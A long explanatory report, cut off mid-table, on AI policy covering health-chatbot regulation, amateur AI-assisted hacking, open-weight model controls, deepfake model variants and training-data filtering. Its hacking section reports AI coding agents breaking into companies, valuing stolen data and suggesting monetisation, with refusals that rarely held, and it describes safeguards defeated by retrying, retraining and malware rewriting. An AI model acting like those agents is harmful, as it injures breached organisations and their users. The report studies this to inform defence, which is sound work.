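The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies if the woman's doctor enters her test results into an AI program. It binds most doctors and hospitals, health insurers, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital that sends identifiable records to an AI vendor generally needs a contract that limits what the vendor may do with them.

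The woman can also download the same results and upload them to a chatbot. HIPAA gives her a right to a copy and does not restrict what she does with it. The law protects records based on who holds them, regardless of how sensitive they are. It normally does not bind the chatbot company, because the company is not her doctor or insurer and is not working for either.

Consumer protection law covers part of what HIPAA leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as promising to keep health data private and then sharing it. It also enforces a rule that requires companies offering personal health records to tell users about breaches, including disclosures the users did not authorise. In 2023 the drug-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of passing health information to advertisers. The breach rule probably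 covers a chatbot that gathers a user's records from several sources, but it is less clear whether it applies when a user pastes a single blood test into an ordinary chat.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, generally requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than they need to provide the service, and lets residents sue over violations. In the EU and Britain, data protection law gives health data extra protection no matter who holds it, including a chatbot company.

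The FTC can also act against false claims about how well a product works. A company that advertised, without evidence, that its chatbot could rule out heart attacks would risk action by both the FTC and the FDA. A company that made no claims would be much safer, even if its chatbot gave the same bad answers. These laws therefore give companies a stronger reason to be modest in their marketing than to improve the answers.

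### Testing with ordinary people before release

Regulators could require companies to test health chatbots on laypeople before release. The case for this rests mainly on the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which models did well alone but much worse in conversation with the public.

The FDA's discussion paper partly addresses this question. According to Innolitics, it proposes testing the software in stages, beginning with benchmark tests that include whether it asks the right follow-up questions. Companies could then try it on past cases, run it alongside normal care with its answers hidden, test it with trained actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or run a study with real patients. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, and sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

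Actors are a poor substitute for laypeople. An actor can follow a script that leaves out a symptom, but whoever writes it has to guess which symptom a patient would leave out. Actors also don't reproduce cases where people hear a correct suggestion and don't follow it.

One objection is cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. That is a fair worry about full clinical trials, but tests with volunteers can be cheap. Paying all 1,298 participants in the 2024 trial £2.25 each would cost about £2,900. Doctors' and researchers' time would add a good deal to that, but a large AI company could still easily afford it.

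Another objection is that a test soon goes out of date. Innolitics argues that a study before release covers one version of a model with one group of people, and prefers continuous checks afterwards. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring later. This is risky for chest pain, because the company sees the conversation but usually doesn't learn whether a woman who stops replying has recovered, gone to hospital or died.

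Small tests also miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous reassurance in one conversation in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 relevant conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Volunteers would have to act out an illness, as in the 2024 trial, because researchers can't ethically leave people in real pain alone with an unproven chatbot. A test with laypeople is best at catching common failures of communication. A reasonable pass mark would be that people using the chatbot recognise emergencies at least as often as people relying on their usual methods.

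### Regulating by actual use

A testing rule under device law would not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use. Several groups therefore want regulators to look at what a product does. In letters to Congress in April 2026, mostly about mental health chatbots, the AMA (2026), the largest association of American doctors, argued that regulatory status should not depend "solely" on marketing claims. According to Healthcare Dive, the AMA reasoned that a chatbot can move from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance within a single exchange. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) likewise find, in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of intended use.

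It is hard to say where health rules should stop, because people also use search engines, video sites and online forums to decide whether to see a doctor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that tools outside the statutory definition of a device should stay outside the rules. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that could do a doctor's work, which the states have traditionally regulated.

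A company could also respond to the rule by making its chatbot refuse medical questions. That would protect people from bad advice, but it would take good advice away from people with no doctor to ask. A rule could reduce this risk by always allowing a chatbot to tell someone to seek emergency care.

A narrower version would regulate only the medical functions of a general product. The FDA's approach to products with several functions already allows this in principle. A dedicated health section would be the easiest place to start. But if the rules stopped there, a company could avoid them by closing the section and answering the same questions in the main chat window, probably without the patient's records. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover medical advice wherever it appears, perhaps only for services with more than a certain number of users.

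## How much harm do amateurs do to computer security with AI?

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted hacking amateurs do. In the best-documented case, a man with little skill used AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs themselves, to break into at least 14 companies. But skilled criminals and government hackers use the same kind of agents, and victims often can't tell which kind of attacker they faced. Amateurs also cause accidental harm when they publish AI-written software that exposes its users' data.

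Computer security does not require a licence, so an amateur is someone who has neither trained nor worked in it. This background is harder to check than whether a litigant has a lawyer. At least one widely reported "amateur" hacker had done such work for a living.

### The known cases

The fullest record comes from a young man who, researchers believe, lives in Addis Ababa. He broke into a server and ran two coding agents on it, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The server's owner discovered him, copied his working folder and gave it to OALABS, a security research group, which published its findings in June 2026. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions, including everything he had typed and every tool the agents had used, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*.

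He often typed little more than "recon this" and left Claude to find a way in, write the code and collect the data. After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating the value of the stolen data. The agents rarely refused. The logs contain ten policy blocks, nine from Claude and one from Codex, in fewer than one session in 100. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the data, and they seldom stopped him for long.

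He was much worse at hiding his identity. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later revealed his home internet address while checking whether someone had hacked him. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. An intruder still copied the 14 companies' data and passwords, but nobody has published an estimate of what that cost them.

The Seoul case is larger, and the attacker is less of an amateur than the headlines suggest. In October 2026 Seoul police accused seven people of stealing 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 hospitals, private academies, businesses and other organisations. One funeral company lost 1.22 million records, and some of the academies' files contained sensitive information about children. The alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old who studied arts and sport, told investigators that he had taught himself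 to hack from YouTube and blogs (何, 2026, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*). *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026), whose headline says that "anyone can hack" has become reality, called it South Korea's first arrest for large-scale hacking with generative AI.

But from 2019 to 2022 the same man carried out mock attacks for a security company. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that he learned hacking there. He is better described as a former professional without a computing degree. Any rules his employer set for him stopped applying when he left.

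He too was hacking before he took up AI tools. Police date the first break-ins to September 2025, and he began using an AI coding agent and an automated attack tool called Artex only at the end of August 2026. By then the group had broken into about 30 organisations in roughly a year. In the next 44 days it broke into 60, about 16 times the earlier rate. Practice may explain some of the increase, and the figures come from the police, not from a trial. Still, the case is a rare chance to compare the same attackers with and without AI. The group demanded a total of 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 of the organisations.

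A third case, reported in IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026), involves a 15-year-old high school student in Japan. He allegedly used ChatGPT to build software for an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks, an anime company. The attack disrupted the company's services and deleted 46,812 accounts. He faces charges of business obstruction and told the authorities he had no grudge against the company. Given his age, he was almost certainly not a professional. But IBTimes UK calls him a self-taught programmer, and teenagers were breaking into large companies long before chatbots existed, so he might have managed some of the attack without ChatGPT.

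The largest of these campaigns by number of machines was described by Amazon's security team in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in a little over five weeks. (A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so whoever controls it is well placed to get into the rest of the network.) Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical ability and found that commercial AI services had supplied much of the planning and code. The firewalls had login pages open to the whole internet, weak passwords and no second check on the user's identity, and the attacker used no new flaw. When the attacker met a better-defended network, they usually gave up and tried an easier one.

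### Skilled attackers use the same tools

States were early users of AI agents for hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored the group, which succeeded in a few cases.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes attackers ranging from intelligence services to a single activist. One operation, whose methods and targets point to Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Other attackers appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data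 and threatens to publish it. One of them, using AI agents for nearly all the work, broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of the records showed people's political opinions.

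Different kinds of attackers sometimes use the same program. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that attackers used Artex, the tool in the Seoul case, against at least five South Korean lenders in the autumn of 2026. Attackers reportedly also used it to break into the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Artex also has a legitimate use in automating the tests that companies commission on their own systems.

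IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker breached more than 100 company websites for about $50 each in AI usage fees. If that is right, the AI fees for 100 sites came to about $5,000, which many amateurs could afford.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that helps British organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It thought the attackers were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently than people without AI, and searching their targets more thoroughly. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had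 seen. The attacks were also "noisy", meaning that a defender who was watching could easily detect them.

An amateur who relies on known weaknesses doesn't need the skill to discover new ones, and can use AI to search for a forgotten password or an unprotected server. But the rise doesn't mean that new people have taken up hacking, because the total would rise just as fast if existing criminals each attacked several times as many targets, as the Seoul group allegedly did.

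The trend is also very recent. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC's post, experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements may not conflict, since one concerns flaws in general and the other concerns attacks with AI tools. But anyone trying to identify who is behind the rise has only about three months of it to study.

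### Why nobody can count the amateurs

Skill used to be a clue to who was behind an attack. A custom-built tool and a previously unknown flaw led investigators to suspect an experienced, well-funded team. The French-speaking activist had both a scanner written for the campaign and a previously undocumented way to take over sites running WordPress, a common program for building websites. Claude helped develop the WordPress attack. Anthropic concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

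Account records can also mislead investigators. The activist ran the campaign for a month using stolen keys, the codes that let customers' software use an AI model, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. When Lee wrote about the South Korean bank attacks, the police were still trying to find out whether the attacker was one person or an organised group.

Even if investigators identify someone, it may not be clear whether to call them an amateur. Anthropic describes an espionage operation from Changsha, China, in which two operators were computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who was also an independent security researcher, claimed to have earned "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000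 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

The evidence also covers only the attackers who come to light. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, based one of the largest studies of hackers' AI use on logs that the hackers had exposed by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). People who make that mistake are probably less competent than hackers in general. Other kinds of evidence have different gaps.

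| Source of evidence | Attackers it tends to reveal | Attackers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files left on servers (OALABS, Amazon, Cisco Talos) | People who hide their tracks badly | Careful people |
| An AI company's own monitoring (Anthropic) | Users of its hosted models | Users of other companies' models or downloaded ones |
| Arrests (Seoul, Japan) | People within reach of the police | State hackers and people abroad |
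| Victims' reports (NCSC) | Noisy attacks | Attacks nobody notices |

If investigators identify amateurs more often than skilled attackers, known cases could greatly overstate the share of attackers who are amateurs. Suppose 100 people attack companies with AI, and 20 of them are amateurs. If investigators identify half of the amateurs but only one in twenty of the skilled attackers, they will know of ten amateurs and four skilled attackers. Amateurs will then appear to make up 71 percent of attackers instead of 20 percent. Known cases could also understate the share of amateurs. An amateur who fails to get in leaves no breach to investigate, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical.

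The answer also depends on whether one counts attackers or victims. The man in Addis Ababa, an amateur, breached at least 14 companies, while the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate reached about 200 through one software provider. The amateur was one of the two attackers but accounted for only about 7 percent of their combined victims.

The largest published count comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 67.3 percent of these accounts had used AI to make attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The count helps show what attackers do, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many are amateurs, because one person can open several accounts and a tool no longer shows how skilled the person who asked for it is.

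The lack of a figure for the amateurs' share matters less for professional safeguards here than it does in the courts, because professional rules don't bind most deliberate attackers, skilled or not. A ShinyHunters affiliate has no employer to discipline them, and a state hacker's employer ordered the attack. The figure would still show whether AI is creating attackers who would otherwise have done nothing.

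### How much does AI help a novice?

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as web search. The best way to measure it is to give some novices AI, give others only the web, and compare the results.

Few such trials have used security tasks. Meta ran one in 2024 with 62 of its employees, half of them novices at hacking. Each tried one hacking exercise using only the web, then a similarly difficult one using the web and Llama 3, Meta's model at the time. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model. But participants had to carry out Llama 3's advice themselves, whereas current agents run the commands, read the results and try again without help. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices can do in 2026. There doesn't seem to be a large public trial with current agents.

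The next best evidence comes from watching real attackers. Cisco Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. One user, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, used AI to write a basic program for flooding websites with traffic from such devices. He understood little of the code and struggled to fix it when it went wrong. Another, whom Talos rates as a junior to intermediate security tester, had an AI try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. At the other extreme, a team's well-designed system of specialised agents broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, with no human involvement during the attacks.

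Anthropic seems to disagree. One of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Part of the difference comes from the cases, since Anthropic picked the most striking operations it had found, while the exposed logs include plenty of failures. The two conclusions are also compatible, because AI can make a novice capable of attacks that once took an expert and still help the expert more. The man in Addis Ababa fits both accounts. He broke into 14 companies but apparently couldn't turn the data into money.

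Researchers have run better trials in biology because of fears that AI could help novices make dangerous pathogens. Two trials from 2026 had very different results.

| | On a computer | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* |
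| Comparison | Novices with AI or with only the internet | 153 novices with AI or with only the internet |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2% completed the work with AI, 6.6% without |

The laboratory result doesn't rule out an effect. Only nine people completed the main sequence of tasks, four with AI and five without, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4. Their range for that estimate was 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

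One likely reason for the contrast is that laboratory work takes manual skill. A chatbot can explain how to keep cells alive, but the novice still has to do it without contaminating them. Lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because the models also gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The tasks also differed between the studies.

Hacking is much closer to the computer-based study, because the target, the tools and the stolen goods are all digital. An agent can carry out nearly every step itself, so a novice has fewer chances to make mistakes. The novice may even be a hindrance, since Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, as Bean and colleagues had found with medical advice. With an agent, a novice may only have to name a target, rather than ask a chatbot the right questions and understand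 its answers.

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The test had no deliberately planted flaw. A novice with unrestricted access to such a model could in principle attempt anything the model can do, which is one reason companies restrict what their strongest models will do for the public.

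There are still reasons to expect novices to achieve less in real attacks than in tests. A biology question stays the same while someone works on it, but a company under attack can notice the intruder, change its passwords and call the police. The attacker also has to avoid getting caught and, in most cases, get paid, which can mean finding a buyer who trusts them or collecting a ransom without leaving a trail. An agent can suggest how, as Claude did for the man in Addis Ababa, but a beginner has no contacts and no experience of what gets people caught. These steps may limit novices in hacking the way laboratory work does in biology.

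The evidence makes it likely that AI already lets novices break into poorly defended organisations they could not have entered before. The evidence is much weaker on whether novices can beat good defences or profit from what they steal. A trial could settle part of this by having novices attack a practice network, some with an AI agent and some with only the web, while professional defenders tried to stop them. It should record how many were caught as well as how many got in.

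### Amateurs who write insecure software

Amateurs damage security through careless use of AI as well as through deliberate attacks. For example, they have placed a new burden on bug bounty programmes. Cisco Talos repeatedly saw inexperienced people ask an AI to find flaws in a company's systems and write the reports for them, hoping for a reward. Talos expects most such reports to have little value, and the people who send them can't answer questions about their supposed findings. The company still has to read each report, which leaves less time for real flaws.

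Software that amateurs build with AI is a more serious problem. People who have never programmed can now describe an app to an AI, have it write the code, and put the result online, a practice known as "vibe coding". The app may work well but leave its database open to strangers, and an owner who can't read the code is unlikely to notice.

In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 AI models a set of 80 coding tasks, and 45 percent of the resulting code contained a known type of security flaw. Veracode had picked tasks where such flaws were likely, so the rate for ordinary code should be lower, and models have improved since then. A scan of published apps is more informative. In the same year, an employee of Replit, which sells AI coding tools, and a colleague examined 1,645 apps built with a rival product, Lovable, and found that 170 of them, about 10 percent, let anyone see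 users' information, such as names, email addresses and financial details.

Neither figure shows that amateurs do worse than professionals, who also publish insecure software. A 2022 experiment at Stanford University suggests why they might. Researchers gave 47 people, most of them students, programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was primitive by today's standards, but false confidence is likely to be a bigger problem for someone who can't check the code at all.

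Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a single line of the code himself. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. It held about 35,000 email addresses, private messages and 1.5 million keys to the agents' accounts, which a stranger could have used to post as any of the agents. Wiz told Schlicht, who closed the hole within hours. Schlicht is a technology entrepreneur, not a hobbyist, and could afford expert help, whereas most people who build an app for their sports club have no security company to check it.

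Product security laws are mostly aimed at businesses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will require makers of software and connected devices to design their products securely and fix flaws after release. But it covers only products supplied commercially. A free app can still count as commercial, for instance if its maker earns money from users' data. A hobbyist who gives an app away and earns nothing from it will usually fall outside the Act, however many people install it. The Act also leaves out most websites, so it probably wouldn't cover a site like Moltbook even if a large company ran it.

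The exclusion makes sense because much of the world's software depends on free code that volunteers write in their spare time, and many of them would stop if publishing it made them liable as manufacturers. Lawmakers settled on that compromise when publishing an app still took some skill, so there were fewer hobbyists, and most of them knew a little about security.

Data protection law covers some people whom product law does not. In the EU and Britain, someone who collects strangers' personal data through a public app generally has to keep it secure, even if the app is a hobby, because the exemption for household activities doesn't cover this. But regulators usually learn about a small app only after it has leaked data, and its maker may not know about the duty.

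## What changes when anyone can download the model?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see who uses the model, refuse a request, close an account or take the model back. These were some of the few controls that applied to amateurs, who have no professional licence to lose. Nobody knows how much misuse happens on downloaded models. Such misuse is clearly common with deepfakes, where researchers have counted the files people share. In computer security, most of the best-documented amateurs used hosted services, probably because those services rarely refused them.

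### Which controls disappear

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The company can run them on every exchange | The user decides whether to run any |
| Logs | The company can keep and search them | Any logs stay on the user's machine |
| Bans | The company can close an account | There is no account |
| Updates | The company can fix a weakness for everyone at once | Old copies stay as they were |
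| Recall | The company can switch the model off | Copies keep circulating |
| Trained refusals | The company can strengthen them when users get round them | The user can remove them |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes these losses as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Refusals are the one safeguard in the table that comes with the download, because the maker trains them into the model. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and AISI says this often reverses refusals easily. Its testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they got it to comply by trying again a few times.

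Many people who use open-weight models still go through a host. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Just holding the weights would take five chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, as much as some of the largest data-centre chips have. Most users therefore reach such a model through Moonshot's service or another company's, and either company can filter and log the traffic. An amateur who wants to avoid a host has to rent the hardware or settle for a smaller, weaker model.

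Many image generators, by contrast, run on a good home computer, so an amateur can avoid every control in the table without giving up much quality.

### How much misuse involves downloaded models?

No one seems to have published a figure for the share of AI misuse that involves open-weight models. The next best evidence comes from attack reports that name the model. The attackers appear to have used hosted services in at least three of the four amateur or near-amateur hacking campaigns described earlier (Addis Ababa, Japan and the firewall break-ins).

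Those attackers had little reason to use downloaded models. Hosted models were better and needed no special hardware, and in the Addis Ababa case they rarely refused. If hosts begin to refuse such people reliably, more attackers will probably switch to downloaded models. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if hosts were stricter.

State-linked hackers have a stronger reason to run models locally, since a hosting company's logs could expose an espionage operation. The OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* summarises a report by the South Korean security firm Genians on Kimsuky, a group linked to North Korea. Genians says the group used local AI tools, including language models and coding assistants, to automate attacks, analyse stolen data and write more convincing phishing messages. Nobody had independently confirmed this when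 the OECD recorded it. The entry also mentions GPT-4, a hosted model, so the group may have used both local and hosted models.

Any count of open-weight misuse is a minimum because companies have no logs of how people use downloaded models. Anthropic could analyse the accounts it had banned for hacking because it had records of what their users did. No company can compile an equivalent list for a downloaded model. Investigators have to find the attacker's machine or get a confession, since an attack program rarely shows which model wrote it. Open-weight models probably also make up a smaller share of known cases than of actual cases, since company logs reveal only misuse of hosted models. Careful attackers, who are the hardest to catch, also have the most reason to avoid hosted models.

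### Counting deepfake models

One of the few direct measures of amateur use comes from image generation, because people share their tools in public. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the records of Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites where people publish AI models. They looked for "variants", which are versions of an open-weight image generator trained further to depict one real person.

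Making a variant takes little skill. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, a common method needs as few as 20 pictures of a person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. The result is usually a small add-on file that works with a popular generator such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Anyone who downloads the file can make new pictures of that person without the original photographs or knowing how to train a model.

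The researchers found almost 35,000 deepfake variants, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. Ninety-six percent targeted women, ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the listings indicated that the variant was for making intimate images without consent.

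Much of this is deliberate misuse, and most of the people involved are probably amateurs, because making a convincing fake no longer takes a skilled photo retoucher. The count measures tools rather than pictures, though, and a download may lead to a thousand abusive pictures or none. One person can download hundreds of variants, and some people may have wanted a harmless parody of a politician. But the count also misses variants that people trained at home and never shared. Someone targeting a classmate or former partner would probably make one that way.

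*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), a study of more than 40 million images and 230,000 models on Civitai, also found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and deepfakes, mostly targeting women.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

If a control works only on hosted models, its value depends partly on how soon people can download an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

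Other estimates are mostly a little longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models' hacking ability using a specialised Epoch index.

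AISI's tests are the most relevant to hacking because they include simulated attacks on whole networks. In July 2026, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months between closed and downloadable models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports later tests of Kimi on three new networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before people could download Kimi's weights.

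| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 by December |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best available | 4.4 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
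| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Simulated network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so public tests may understate how far behind open models are.

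A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so real companies should be harder to break into.

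### What a few months buys

If a company lets only vetted security researchers use a new model's hacking abilities, most amateurs won't have those abilities until a downloadable model catches up, which on these figures takes about half a year or less. In that time, defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws. The delay helps a software company that updates its product within weeks a lot, but it does almost nothing for organisations that have left the same weak password on their firewalls for years, which were the ones amateurs broke into.

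Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An amateur with a downloaded model may therefore learn about a flaw from its fix, and defenders may have only days to install an update.

The gap also doesn't measure whether an older model is good enough to do harm. A criminal can keep using a downloaded model after better ones appear, and it will work just as well against a network that hasn't changed. Downloadable models have for years been good enough to make many deepfakes, so restricting the newest hosted generator does little to stop someone who has already downloaded one.

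Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the prices of the developers' own hosted services, so someone running a model privately might pay more. DeepSeek's model also made less progress in the attack than the others. But an amateur who attacks many poorly defended targets may prefer a cheaper model to a more capable one.

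### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A company that can't control a model after release can still control what the model learns beforehand. Refusal training teaches a model not to give out dangerous information it has learned, while filtering tries to keep the model from learning it by removing material on a dangerous subject from the training text.

In the largest open experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in one version used a small AI classifier to choose which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of documents in the main training stage. The models trained on filtered text did poorly on questions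 used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

Then the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the missing subject. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models read). Users could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 steps is not many, because someone who can run 100 can usually run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get. Their biology documents and test questions came from a larger collection that also covers chemistry and computer security and cost over $200,000 to make.

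Most amateurs could not do this retraining, but they may not have to. If one skilled person restores the missing knowledge and uploads the result, everyone else can download it.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of question. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could simply read it, so the AI may add little. This point is less reassuring for hacking, where an agent can look up a technique and carry it out for someone who wouldn't understand it.

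More precise filters may work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about thirtyfold. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than those tested.

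Later work is less encouraging about how well filtering withstands retraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also tested filtering on medicine, removing the most medical fifth of the training text. Retraining on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, made the filtered one-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one. When Glarou and Jaggi also deliberately made the model worse at medical text at regular intervals during the original training, the retraining needed rose about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still only about twenty short novels.

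The figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens differ partly because the two studies defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical text as well as a small unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested models by asking them questions. A model can probably pick up a subject's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts.

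Another method is meant to confine a model's knowledge of a subject to one part of the model, which is then deleted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this method on models with at most 254 million parameters, and predicts that, like filtering, it will be vulnerable to information supplied later.

### Moonshot's attempt

Companies rarely filter the training data of a large commercial model and publish what difference it made, but Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model improving at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

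Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and asked it to write working attacks, with three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
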